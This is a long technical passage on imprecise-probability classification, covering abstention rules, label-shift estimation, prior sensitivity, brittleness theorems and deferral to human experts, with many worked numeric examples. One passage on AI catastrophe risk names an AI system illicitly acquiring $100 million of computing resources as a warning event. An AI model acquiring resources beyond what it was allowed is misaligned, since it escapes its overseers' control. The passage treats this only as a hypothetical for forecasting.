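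One remedy is to remove the least plausible distributions before looking for the worst one. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* keeps only distributions whose likelihood is at least α times the highest, the same criterion as for the sets of well-fitting networks. For example, if a car has crossed a hazard five times without crashing, crash probabilities up to 0.37 remain plausible with α = 0.1. After fifty safe crossings, only those up to 0.045 do. An analyst could similarly drop priors that predicted the training data poorly, though the choice of α would then affect how often the system abstains.

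The paper tests this idea in a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three hazards and has a better average reward than a safe detour, but about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. An agent that used its best estimates and maximised average reward always took the short route. A second agent also used best estimates but was designed to limit its worst outcomes. While the data contained no crash, it estimated the risk as zero and took the short route. A third agent was also designed to limit its worst outcomes, but it took into account every plausible crash probability. It never crashed, but it gave up the short route's higher average reward even when there was enough data to estimate the risk well.

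The sacrifice in average performance can be small. The same paper describes a network trained on images of tissue and tested on images with five levels of corruption. The cautious method did at least as well as the alternatives on the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of losses. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs when the corruption was mild and lower when it was severe.

### The epistemic reject option

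Some cases are so noisy that no system could predict them well, however much data it had. Franc and Paplham propose answering such cases and abstaining only where the training data are too limited. They compare the system's prediction with the one it would make if it knew the true parameters. The expected difference in loss is the regret, and the system abstains if the regret exceeds a chosen threshold δ.

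Their running example predicts a number rather than a class. The input x follows a standard normal distribution, so nearly all cases lie between −3 and 3. The outcome has a mean of 0.5x + 1 and a noise variance of

0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)²

which is about 2.7 at x = 0. The loss is the squared error. A system that knew all this would predict the mean, and its expected loss would equal the noise variance. If abstaining cost 1, it would answer only for x between about −12.7 and −3.3, where the noise is low but there are hardly any cases.

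Next, Franc and Paplham treat the slope and intercept as unknown. The system has ten training cases and a normal prior centred on zero for each parameter. Its expected loss at x is now the noise variance plus the posterior variance of the estimated mean. The noise variance would remain even if the parameters were known, so only the posterior variance is regret.

Franc and Paplham use an abstention cost of 2 for the ordinary Bayesian rule. At x = 0, in the middle of the data, the noise alone exceeds that cost, so the rule abstains. Their epistemic rule answers at x = 0, because the data determine the mean well there, and abstains further out, where the mean is uncertain.

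The regret is an average over one posterior, so it depends on the prior. To see how much, let us treat the noise variance as 2.7 everywhere and suppose that the ten inputs average 0 and their squares average 1. If the slope and intercept both have prior variance λ, the regret at x is

(x² + 1) / (10/2.7 + 1/λ)

At x = 3, this is 2.1 for λ = 1 and 0.73 for λ = 0.1. With δ = 1, the system abstains under the prior with λ = 1 and answers under the prior with λ = 0.1.

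An overconfident prior can do more damage. With λ = 0.01, the prior pulls every prediction towards zero. At x = 2, the true mean is 2, but the system predicts about 0.07 on average. It calculates a regret of 0.05, so it answers, although the actual regret is about 3.7. The regret formula does not use the observed outcomes, so data that contradict the prior cannot raise the calculated regret.

Classification has the same problem. When all errors are equally bad, the regret is

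(average over the posterior of the highest class probability) − (highest class probability after averaging)

Consider again the two cases that both had an average probability of 0.52 for class A. For the case on which the models give A 0.52 and 0.53, the regret is zero, because both models choose A. For the case on which they give 0.40 and 0.95, it is 0.156. The regret therefore separates two cases that the ordinary score could not. But in the second case it also changes with the weights of the models, which depend on the prior:

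| Posterior weight of the second model | Most probable class | Its probability | Regret | Decision if δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | B | 0.57 | 0.045 | Answer B |
| 22% | A | 0.52 | 0.156 | Abstain |
| 90% | A | 0.90 | 0.020 | Answer A |

An analyst with one prior sees only one of these rows. Using the whole set of priors would show them all. If the second model's weight can be anywhere from 5% to 90%, the regret is up to 0.19 for answering A and up to 0.81 for answering B. A system that limits worst-case regret to 0.1 therefore abstains.

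Franc and Paplham tested their rule on simulated data from cubic curves, with 3,000 trials for each training set size. The rule had the lowest average regret across coverage levels at every size, though it was almost identical to the ordinary Bayesian rule when data were scarce. They drew the true curves from the prior, so the experiment does not show what happens when the prior is wrong.

### When the class frequencies have changed

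If the only doubt is about class frequencies, an analyst may be able to estimate them instead of testing a range. This requires a batch of cases from the new population, but not their labels. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, use a method by Saerens and colleagues (2002) that alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust each case's class probabilities to the current estimate of the frequencies, with the same correction that an analyst can apply to a network's logits.
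2. Average the new probabilities over all the cases to get the next estimate of the frequencies.

The procedure usually starts with the training frequencies and repeats the steps until the estimates stabilise. It is an example of expectation-maximisation, a general way to fit models with unobserved quantities.

Suppose a classifier uses only a medical test that is positive for 85% of people with a disease and 15% of people without it. Half of the training cases had the disease, so the classifier gives the disease a probability of 0.85 after a positive test and 0.15 after a negative one. In the new population, 36% of tests are positive. Successive estimates of the disease's frequency fall from 50% to 40%, then 35%, and settle at 30%.

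With d = 0.2, the system originally answered "disease" after a positive test and "healthy" after a negative one, both with probability 0.85. After the adjustment, the probability of disease given a positive test falls to 0.71, so the system abstains. The probability of being healthy given a negative test rises to 0.93, so it still answers "healthy" in that case.

The threshold stays at 0.8 if the system applies it to the adjusted probabilities. Using the original probabilities, the system should now answer "disease" only when the probability of disease is above 0.90 and "healthy" when it is below 0.37.

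Thresholds tuned to the old population can be unsuitable for the new one. Shrikumar and colleagues trained networks on film reviews and on pictures of cats and dogs, using equal numbers of positives and negatives, then tested them on data with twice as many negatives as positives. The table shows the share of positives that the networks identified after abstaining on 30% of cases, with false alarms limited to 1% of negatives. Without abstention, the shares were 36% for the reviews and 33% for the pictures.

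| How the system chose cases to reject | Reviews, original | Reviews, adjusted | Pictures, original | Pictures, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected gain in positives identified | 62% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Probability closest to 0.5 | 44% | 56% | 41% | 52% |
| Thresholds tuned on the old population | 70% | 59% | 62% | 53% |

At this rejection rate, adjusting the probabilities helped the first two methods but harmed the third. At 15%, it helped all three. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that thresholds tuned on one set of class frequencies may not suit another.

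The adjustment also needs accurate probabilities for every class, not just the most probable one. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) offer a method that relies less on this accuracy in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. The method counts the predicted classes of the most confident cases, then works through the rest from most to least confident, adjusting each one and updating the count. It estimated class frequencies more accurately than expectation-maximisation on two image datasets, but it assumes that nearly all the confident predictions are correct.

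A small batch gives only a rough estimate of how common the disease is. If 36 of 100 people test positive, a 95% interval for its frequency runs from about 17% to 43%. The analyst can use this interval as the set of priors. The probability of "healthy" after a negative test is then at least 0.88, so the system answers. After a positive test, the probability of "disease" could be as low as 0.54, so the system abstains. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that most of these methods need a batch and do not handle frequencies that keep changing as cases arrive.

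### When the features change too

All these estimates assume that the features keep the same distribution within each class. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of flu season, when more people have flu but its symptoms stay the same. The assumption held in their experiments because they changed only the proportions of the classes.

A new strain with different symptoms would violate the assumption. In the medical example, suppose half of the new population has the disease, as in training, but the test now detects only 57% of cases. It still gives a false positive for 15% of healthy people. The share of positive tests is again 36%, so the method again estimates the frequency at 30%. After a negative test, the system answers "healthy" with a stated probability of 0.93, but the true probability is 0.66, so it should have abstained.

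More unlabelled cases would not reveal the mistake, because both explanations predict the same share of positive tests. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states more generally that the type of change is difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Labelling even a modest random sample of new cases would help, because the two explanations predict different disease rates among people who test negative (7% and 34%).

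Other methods address changes in the features. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, consider a classifier trained on photographs of cats that later has to classify paintings of cats. One of their scores compares a new case's distance from training cases the network classified correctly with its distance from those it misclassified. The system abstains on cases that are relatively close to the misclassified ones, without estimating the new class frequencies.

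If the new population can differ from the old one in any way, some abstention is unavoidable. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee must then either assume some structure or let the system abstain on some cases. One approach, PQ learning, requires few errors on the new population and few rejections on the old one. It makes no assumption about how the two are related, but it does not guarantee few rejections on the new population, so the system may reject almost every new case if the populations have little in common.

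### Returning several classes

The best action may be clear even when the classification depends on the prior. Suppose diseases A and B need the same drug and C needs a different one. Two priors give posteriors for A, B and C of (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) and (0.35, 0.58, 0.07). The most probable disease changes from A to B, but the probability that the patient has one of the two is at least 0.93. If giving the wrong drug has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, giving the drug for A and B has an expected loss of at most 0.07. The system should therefore return "A or B", which is enough to choose the treatment.

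The analyst has to calculate the lower probability of "A or B" directly. Adding the separate lower probabilities gives 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold and would lead to an unnecessary abstention. The sum is too low because the two minimums occur under different priors.

A list can also be useful when A and B need different drugs, if a further test can tell them apart at a small loss. Suppose the test adds a loss of 0.1. Returning "A or B" and running the test then gives a loss of at most 0.17, compared with 0.20 for abstaining and at least 0.60 for naming either disease alone.

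Corani and Antonucci's experiments suggest that such lists are often short and usually contain the right class. Their 40 data sets had 3.6 classes on average. On prior-dependent cases, the credal version of Bayesian model averaging returned 2.3 classes on average, and the list contained the true class 90% of the time, compared with 52% for the best single guess. The lists are somewhat less useful than these figures suggest, because 17 of the data sets have only two classes, and returning both is always correct but gives no more information than abstaining.

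A list of the most probable classes can leave out an unlikely but dangerous one. If C in the earlier example is fatal without prompt treatment, and missing it has a loss of 10 rather than 1, returning "A or B" has a worst-case expected loss of 0.70. Abstaining has a loss of only 0.20, so it is better as long as whoever takes over the case checks for C.

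## Judging whether more data would settle the case

Another test or more labeled training cases may make a prior-dependent classification stable. For this to happen, the competing hypotheses must predict different observations, and no prior in the set can give zero probability to a hypothesis that another prior allows.

### How fast priors converge

Suppose the prior for A lies between 0.01 and 0.5, so the prior odds run from 1:99 to 1:1. Each new observation favours A by 1.2 to 1, and the observations are independent, so n of them multiply the odds by 1.2ⁿ.

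| Observations | Lowest probability of A | Highest probability of A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | B, with a tie at the top of the range |
| 13 | 0.10 | 0.91 | Prior-dependent |
| 25 | 0.49 | 0.99 | Prior-dependent |
| 26 | 0.54 | 0.99 | Stable, A |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.999 | Stable, A |

If each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the most sceptical prior, 0.01, gives a posterior probability above one half after 26 observations. The prior odds are 99 to 1 against, and 1.2²⁶, about 114, is the first power of 1.2 above 99. If each ratio is 1, the posterior probabilities still range from 0.01 to 0.5 however many observations arrive.

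The range widens before it narrows. Its width is 0.49 at the start and 0.82 after 13 observations, so an analyst who checked only the width at that point might stop collecting data when more would settle the case.

Real observations rarely all favour the same hypothesis. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B. Seeing it favours A by 1.2 to 1, and not seeing it favours B by 1.25 to 1. If A is true, the log odds in its favour rise by an average of only 0.020 per observation. Overcoming odds of 99 to 1 against A then takes about 230 observations, instead of the 26 needed if every observation favoured A by 1.2 to 1.

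Stronger evidence outweighs the prior much faster. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) describes a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the biased coin is 0.91. Someone who thought the bag held a million coins would put that probability at only 0.001 after ten heads, but above one half after 20.

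When a parameter can take any value in a range, the second condition becomes Cromwell's rule, which requires the prior to give some probability to every neighbourhood of every possible value. If the prior satisfies this rule and the model has finitely many parameters and includes the true distribution, the posterior converges on the truth under mild conditions.

Priors can also converge on a wrong answer, so their agreement shows only that the choice of prior no longer matters. If the model leaves out the true distribution, the posterior usually settles on the closest distribution the model contains. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of fitting a normal distribution to data that are not normal. The fit gets the mean and standard deviation right, but it can understate the probability of a value six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of 14 million.

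### Near-ignorance and imperfect observations

The imprecise Dirichlet model starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of each class, and the range narrows as counts accumulate. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, by Piatti, Zaffalon, Trojani and Hutter, proves that the range usually does not narrow if observers can mistake one class for another. The result applies to every near-ignorant set of priors. If the data have a positive probability whatever the true class proportions are, and that probability varies continuously with the proportions, then any quantity that had the widest possible range before the data keeps it afterwards.

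Suppose we test ten people for a disease, five tests are positive, and s is 1. If the test is perfect, the probability that the next person is ill ranges from 5/11 to 6/11 (0.45 to 0.55). If the test errs 1% of the time in each direction, the range is 0 to 1. The range would still be 0 to 1 after a million tests, or with an error rate of one in a billion.

The difference comes from the most extreme priors. A perfect test rules out the hypothesis that everyone is ill as soon as it finds one healthy person, but with an imperfect test, all five negative results could be errors. Five errors are very improbable, but some priors in the set put so much probability on everyone being ill that errors remain the more likely explanation. A prior that puts all but a billionth of its hidden observation in "ill" still gives the next person a 99.6% chance of being ill after those results.

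Data can move the bounds if some results are free of error. One positive result from a test that never gives false positives raises the lower probability of illness above 0, and one negative result from a test that never misses the disease brings the upper probability below 1. The other option is to exclude the extreme priors. If the share of the hidden observation in each class must lie between 0.025 and 0.975, the range in the example returns to about 0.45 to 0.55. Piatti and colleagues report that learning resumed in early experiments once they excluded the extremes, but they see no principled way to choose the cutoffs.

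Most users of the imprecise Dirichlet model assume their observations are free of errors. Piatti and colleagues consider this hard to justify but acknowledge that it has given useful results in several applications, and they don't resolve the conflict. Applying the model to the test results and correcting for errors afterwards is worse, because it can produce negative probabilities. If a test errs 10% of the time in each direction and ten results are all negative, the corrected lower probability of illness is −0.125.

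The same problem affects classifiers, because training labels often contain mistakes. An analyst who models those mistakes explicitly should first check that the set of priors leaves out the extremes.

### When an observation widens the range

Sometimes a new observation widens the range whatever its result. Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied this effect in the 1990s under the name "dilation". *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) defines it as a posterior range that contains the prior range and extends beyond it on at least one side. The temporary widening in the 26-observation example isn't dilation, because the lower end of the range rises with every observation.

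Suppose a case belongs to A with probability 0.6 under every prior. A detector lights up for A and stays dark for B, or does the opposite if it is wired backwards. The chance of backward wiring ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the priors. Whether the detector lights up or stays dark, the probability of A then ranges from 0.14 to 0.93. The analyst could therefore have known in advance that either reading would make a stable case depend on the prior.

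Repeating the reading on the same case adds no information. A single reading on a case whose class is known would show how the detector is wired, and the detector would then classify every case correctly.

Dilation also raises the question of whether the system should use the reading at all. A system that ignores the detector and always answers A is right 60% of the time under every prior. But once the detector has lit up, answering A might be right only 14% of the time, so a cautious system abstains. It would also abstain if the detector stayed dark. The worst prior is one that makes backward wiring likely if the detector lit up, and unlikely if it stayed dark.

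Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, studies this inconsistency using the example of a policy tested in one population and considered for another. Its effect in the first population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effects in the two populations differ by at most 1. The decision-maker also believes that the expected effect in the second population is 0. Before any data arrive, always approving the policy therefore has an expected loss of 0 under every prior.

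Now suppose a perfectly accurate study reveals the effect in the first population. If the effect is −2, the worst case in the second population is a loss of 3. If it is 2, the worst case is a gain of 1. The average worst-case loss from always approving is now 1, although the policy has not changed. For a study that is right with probability p, this average is 2p − 1, so the discrepancy grows as the study becomes more accurate.

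According to Lim, the inconsistency arises because the analysis picks a separate worst prior for each result, and the combination contradicts the decision-maker's belief that the expected effect is 0. In the example, under that belief, expecting an effect of −3 after the first result means expecting 3 after the second. Lim proves that, when every prior gives the same probabilities to the data, only one kind of set of priors is guaranteed to avoid the inconsistency. The priors in such a set differ only in how they spread probability among parameter values that the data can't distinguish, and the spread within one group of such values doesn't limit the spread within another. For other sets, Lim recommends choosing the whole decision rule before seeing the data.

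A wide range of possible effects doesn't always leave the decision unsettled. After a perfect study with a result of 2, the effect in the second population could be anything from 1 to 3, and no further study of the first population can narrow that range. But approving is the right decision for every effect in it.

### Brittleness

In the examples so far, the analysts agreed on what each hypothesis predicts. In the 26-observation example, they all accepted the ratio of 1.2. If they instead allowed any ratio from 0.95 to 1.5, each observation would lower the lowest probability of A and raise the highest. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan study an extreme form of this disagreement.

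*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) gives the example of estimating the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. The analyst fixes the prior for the distribution's first k moments (the averages of X, X², and so on up to Xᵏ) and allows every prior that agrees with it. For any k and any number of observations, the posterior estimate of the mean can be anything from almost 0 to almost 1 if the measurements are precise enough. This happens even though the first moment is the mean itself, so the analyst has already fixed the prior for the quantity being estimated.

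A second theorem covers small changes to a single model. Again, with sufficiently precise data, such changes can move the posterior estimate to almost any value that the model allows.

Two nearly identical models can give very different estimates from a single measurement of 0.5. The first model is a family of smooth distributions whose means run from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior over the family. Its posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. The second model is the same, except that all the distributions other than those with means close to 1 have a very narrow gap around 0.5, where their density is a billion times lower. The measurement falls in the gap, so it practically rules out the distributions that have one, and the posterior estimate is close to 1. Narrowing the gap brings the two models as close together as we like, and their estimates still differ this much as long as the measurement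 is precise enough to fall inside the gap.

An obvious repair is to limit how much the probability of the data can vary. Owhadi and colleagues try this on the question of how likely a value is to exceed 0.75, in a set-up where the highest prior estimate is 0.5. They require every distribution to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. The highest posterior estimate is then

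1 / (1 + 1/α²)

With α = 1, the highest estimate equals the prior estimate of 0.5, and nobody can learn anything because all the distributions predict the data equally well. With α = 2 it is 0.8, and with α = 10 it is 0.99. If the limit applies to each observation separately, more data make the problem worse by raising the highest estimate. With a tolerance of 10% per observation, it is 0.87 after ten observations and 0.9999 after fifty.

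### Replies to the brittleness theorems

The theorems need very precise measurements. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), by Owhadi and Scovel, gives a bound for one observation with precision δ. If the prior for the first k moments is uniform, the highest posterior estimate of the mean is at least

1 − 4e × (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k + 1))

where e is about 2.718. To guarantee an estimate of 0.9 or more with one fixed moment, δ has to be about one millionth. With five fixed moments it has to be about 10⁻²³, far finer than any instrument can measure. The range could still be wide at lower precision, since the formula gives only a guaranteed minimum. But Owhadi and colleagues agree that, at a fixed precision, brittleness disappears once the analyst fixes enough moments.

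They also agree that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with the naive credal classifier with categorical features. For continuous features, they suggest using coarser models. *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017) mentions a related remedy by Miller and Dunson, which updates on the data being close to the observed values instead of exactly equal to them. At the time, it was an open question whether this works in general.

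Another reply measures the closeness of two models differently. In the second theorem, models are close if they give similar probabilities to all the data that might have occurred, and a narrow gap hardly changes those probabilities. Sprungk instead compares the log-likelihoods of the data that did occur, averaged over the parameter values. By this measure the two models in the example are about 21 units apart, because the gap lies exactly where the measurement fell.

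For distances of this kind, Sprungk proves that a small change in the prior has a limited effect on the posterior. If the likelihood is scaled so that its highest possible value is 1, and Z is its average under the prior, then two priors that differ by a total variation distance of D give posteriors that differ by at most 2D/Z. With D = 0.01 and Z = 0.5, the limit is 0.04. With the same D and Z = 0.02, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing because total variation distance can't exceed 1.

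Z usually falls as data become more plentiful or more precise, so Sprungk's result also implies that the posterior becomes more sensitive to the prior. After the 26 observations, for example, moving the lowest prior from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the posterior from 0.54 to 0.70. More data would remove the effect in that example. But with a continuous parameter, a slightly different prior can exclude a tiny range around the true value, and the two posteriors then converge on different values. They may still give the same classification. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and one prior excludes every value from 59% to 61%, both posteriors still become almost certain that the coin favours heads.

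Critics can also object that the worst priors are artificial, because someone has to design the gap after seeing the measurement. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior depends on the data in every analysis that searches a set of priors. This includes the exact tests for credal classifiers, but every prior those tests consider is one that somebody might hold. A set defined by a few moments also contains priors that nobody would defend. The theorems are therefore a good reason to specify what each hypothesis predicts, but a weaker reason to distrust Bayesian classification in general.

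### Hypotheses that predict the same data

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that some disagreements between priors will persist because the available evidence fits both sides equally well. Its main example is the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. In one account, loosely based on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, advanced AI is like an incoming asteroid. In another, based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Both accounts fit everything that has happened so far, so another year without a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the posterior stays close to the prior.

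Averaging over many models doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one group of models puts the risk at 90% and another at 5%. If one framework weights the first group 1,000 to 1 over the second, and another framework does the reverse, their averages are still about 90% and 5%.

Supporters of the two accounts may even interpret the same event in opposite ways. Suppose a new AI system finds a large number of unknown security flaws. One side raises its estimate of the risk because it thinks capabilities are growing faster than control, while the other lowers its estimate because it expects the warning to bring regulation. The essay models the gap between them as a random walk. If the gap starts 10 steps wide and each event changes it by one step, closing it takes an average of 100 events when 45% of events widen it, and 500 when 49% do. If most events widen it, the two sides may never agree.

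One objection is that general knowledge does separate the accounts. Astronomers on a planet that had never been hit could still work out what a moon-sized meteor would do, using physics learned from studying other things. Similarly, people who disagree about AI risk appeal to claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and there is plenty of evidence about all three. The essay's defence is that everyone agrees on the mechanism of a meteor impact, but people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. Each side can also adopt the other's successful predictions about the present without changing its view of the catastrophe.

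The disagreement depends on whether the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 or only close to it. With a ratio of 1.01 per observation, the probability that starts from the most sceptical prior in the first example passes one half after 462 observations, which is not many if everyday events count as observations. The essay's argument works only if the combined evidence stays below a fixed limit however much of it accumulates, and the essay assumes this for AI risk without demonstrating it. Still, the question remains open because the objection doesn't identify any particular evidence that separates the two accounts.

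The essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. Its examples are an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources and, for a new pandemic, sustained transmission between people.

Suppose account A gives such an event a 30% chance each year and account B gives it 5%. A year without the event then favours B by 1.36 to 1, and a year with it favours A by 6 to 1. If the priors for A run from 0.1 to 0.9, eight years in a row without the event are enough to make B more probable than A under every prior. This method works only if the two accounts give the event different probabilities, and it doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is once the event has happened.

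### Simulating the data before collecting them

An analyst can estimate in advance whether a planned set of observations would settle a case. The analyst assumes that A is true, simulates the observations, updates the priors at both ends of the range and records the result. The analyst repeats this many times, then does the same assuming B.

The table does this for the outcome with probability 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B, again with priors for A from 0.01 to 0.5.

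| True class | Observations | Stable, A | Stable, B | Prior-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| A | 400 | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| B | 100 | under 1% | 86% | 14% |
| B | 400 | under 1% | 98% | 2% |

If A is true, the classification will probably still depend on the prior after 100 observations. If it doesn't, it is twice as likely to be wrong as right, because no prior in the set favours A, and slight evidence for B is enough to make B the answer under every prior. With 400 observations, the problem mostly disappears.

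The overall chance of settling the case also depends on the prior. With 100 observations, it is 86% if the prior for A is 0.01 and 57% if it is 0.5. An analyst deciding whether the data are worth collecting should look at both figures.

Owhadi and colleagues suggest a similar calculation for estimates other than a class. It uses simulated data to find the probability that the posterior estimates from two priors differ by more than a chosen amount, then takes the highest such probability over all pairs of priors and all distributions that might have produced the data.

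The simulation should also include any doubt about what the hypotheses predict. Suppose the analyst isn't sure that the outcome has a probability of 0.6 under A and allows anything from 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.5, A predicts the same data as B, so the lowest probability of A can't rise above 0.01, however many observations the analyst collects.

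## Handing the case to a person

When more data would not settle a case, or would arrive too late, the system can defer the case to a person. Deferring is worthwhile only if the person is likely to do better than the system, so the decision depends on both their error rates.

### Comparing the system with the person

Chow's rule gives every abstention the same loss, d. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more general rule. The system defers a case when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss on that case plus the loss from asking. The most uncertain cases are therefore not always the ones to defer. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and asking adds a loss of 0.05. On one case, the system and the expert each have a 40% chance of error, so the system should answer. On another, the system has a 15% chance of error and the expert 2%, so the system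 should defer, because 0.15 is more than 0.07.

A system can learn to make this comparison from records of an expert's past decisions. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced the method, called learning to defer. It trains a classifier and a deferral rule together to minimise the total, over the training cases, of

(1 − s) × loss of the system's answer + s × loss of the expert's answer

where s is 1 if the rule defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier's errors on deferred cases don't count, so it can concentrate on the cases that the expert finds hard.

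If the loss counts errors, this total is hard to minimise, because a small change to the classifier usually leaves the count unchanged. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found one that leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough classifier. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that training on this substitute or its extensions may not find an error-free rule within a limited family, even if one exists.

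When several experts are available, the system can treat each one as an extra option alongside the classes. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) scores each class by its posterior probability and each expert by one minus the expected cost of consulting them. The best choice is the option with the highest score. If class A has a probability of 0.70, a nurse scores 0.75, and a more accurate but more expensive specialist scores 0.72, the case should go to the nurse.

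How often a system defers depends on the penalty for deferring. In one experiment in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the system deferred every final decision when the penalty was less than 0.05, and accuracy was 100% because the simulated human was always right. At a penalty of 0.5, the system worked like an ordinary classifier and was 83% accurate. When the humans could be wrong about intermediate steps, deferring those steps did not help.

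Experts also change over time. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) notes that learning to defer assumes that the person does not learn. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies deferral when an expert's reliability shifts.

### When the system's loss is a range

With a set of priors, the system's expected loss is a range, and often the expert's is too. Suppose a doctor recognises 95% of the members of class A and 70% of the members of class B, and asking the doctor costs 0.05. The doctor's chance of error then depends on how probable A is:

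| Probability of A | Expected loss if the system answers A | Expected loss if it asks the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.150 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.138 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The doctor is the better choice whenever the probability of A is between 0.70 and 0.85. An analyst who compared only the two ranges of losses would miss this, because the system's lowest loss (0.15) is below the doctor's highest (0.175). Those two losses come from different priors, and as with dominance between classes, the comparison has to use the same prior for both.

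The two options have the same expected loss when the probability of A is 0.867. If the probability of A ranges from 0.80 to 0.90, the better option depends on the prior. Asking the doctor has the smaller worst-case loss, 0.15 against 0.20, so a system that minimizes worst-case loss would defer.

A stable case can therefore be worth deferring, as in the range from 0.70 to 0.85. It can also be better to answer a prior-dependent case than to defer it. Suppose A's probability runs from 0.45 to 0.60, the doctor is wrong about 40% of such cases, and asking the doctor adds 0.2 to the loss. Deferring then has an expected loss of 0.60, while answering A has an expected loss of at most 0.55.

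Researchers have tested deferral based on ranges mainly on treatment recommendations. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) estimates a range for a treatment's effect on each person, to allow for unrecorded factors that influenced both who received the treatment and how they fared. The system withholds its recommendation and defers the case if the range includes zero. The error rate on the remaining recommendations fell as the system deferred more cases. *B-Learner* (2023) repeats the experiment with other estimators. These results don't show whether patients would be better off, because that depends on what the experts do with the deferred cases. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) accounts for the experts by learning whether the algorithm or one of several people should handle each case, with a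 cost for each person's decision.

### What the person needs to know

A bare "don't know" leaves the person to start again. A more useful message gives the classes that have not been ruled out, the range of probabilities, the assumption that changes the answer and the fact that would settle the case. In the first worked example, the evidence favoured A by 3 to 1 and the prior for A ran from 0.2 to 0.4, so the message could be: "This is either A or B. The probability of A is between 0.43 and 0.67. A is more likely if it makes up more than 25% of the local population. A recent local count would settle it."

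The message should also give the strength of the evidence separately from the prior. Suppose the evidence favors A by 3 to 1 and the person knows that A makes up 30% of the local population. Together these give A a probability of 0.56. But if the system reports only a posterior of 0.67, calculated with a prior of 0.4, the person may mistake those 2 to 1 odds for the strength of the evidence and combine them with the local frequency. That gives A a probability of 0.46, and the person wrongly chooses B.

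Who should receive the case depends on why the answer is in doubt. An analyst can find the reason by varying one prior at a time.

| What changes the answer | Where to send the case | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The prior on class frequencies | Someone who knows the local population | A local count or estimate |
| The prior on parameters estimated from few cases | Whoever collects the data | More labelled cases with the same unusual features |
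| The choice between models, or the losses | A decision-maker who is accountable for the result | A decision, with reasons, that applies to all similar cases |

Sending a case to the wrong place wastes time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes a similar point about agents built on language models. Looking up more documents cannot reveal what a user meant by an ambiguous request, and asking the user for a missing fact that they don't know either only tries their patience. Asking a clarifying question differs from deferral because the agent keeps control of the task. The agent should ask only if it expects the answer to be worth more than the interruption.

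### The person also has a prior

One objection to deferral is that the person who receives the case has a prior too, usually an unstated one. A colleague with a different prior might classify the same case differently, and the classification would then depend on who is on duty.

The objection is right when the person sees only what the system saw and knows no more about the class frequencies. Such a person can only pick a prior from the range, and an analyst could have made that choice once, in writing, for every case.

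A person with private information may be able to settle the case without a better prior. In the worked example, the posterior odds for A range from 0.75 to 2, depending on the prior. If a doctor examines the patient and finds something that favours A by 4 to 1, the odds then lie between 3 and 8, so A is more probable under every prior. A finding that favours A by only 1.2 to 1 would leave the case prior-dependent. To settle it, the finding has to favour A by more than 1.33 to 1 or B by more than 2 to 1.

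Accountability is a separate reason to defer to a person, though it doesn't make the answer more accurate. If people disagree about how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm, someone has to choose, and it helps if that person can explain the choice and reconsider it after an appeal. But such a dispute usually affects many cases in the same way, so it is better to settle it with a policy than to leave it to each reviewer.

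Deferring to one person can also be dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of an AI system that manages a city's electrical grid and defers to a single human on whether to shut it down. Many people could suffer or die if that human is wrong.

### How people handle deferred cases

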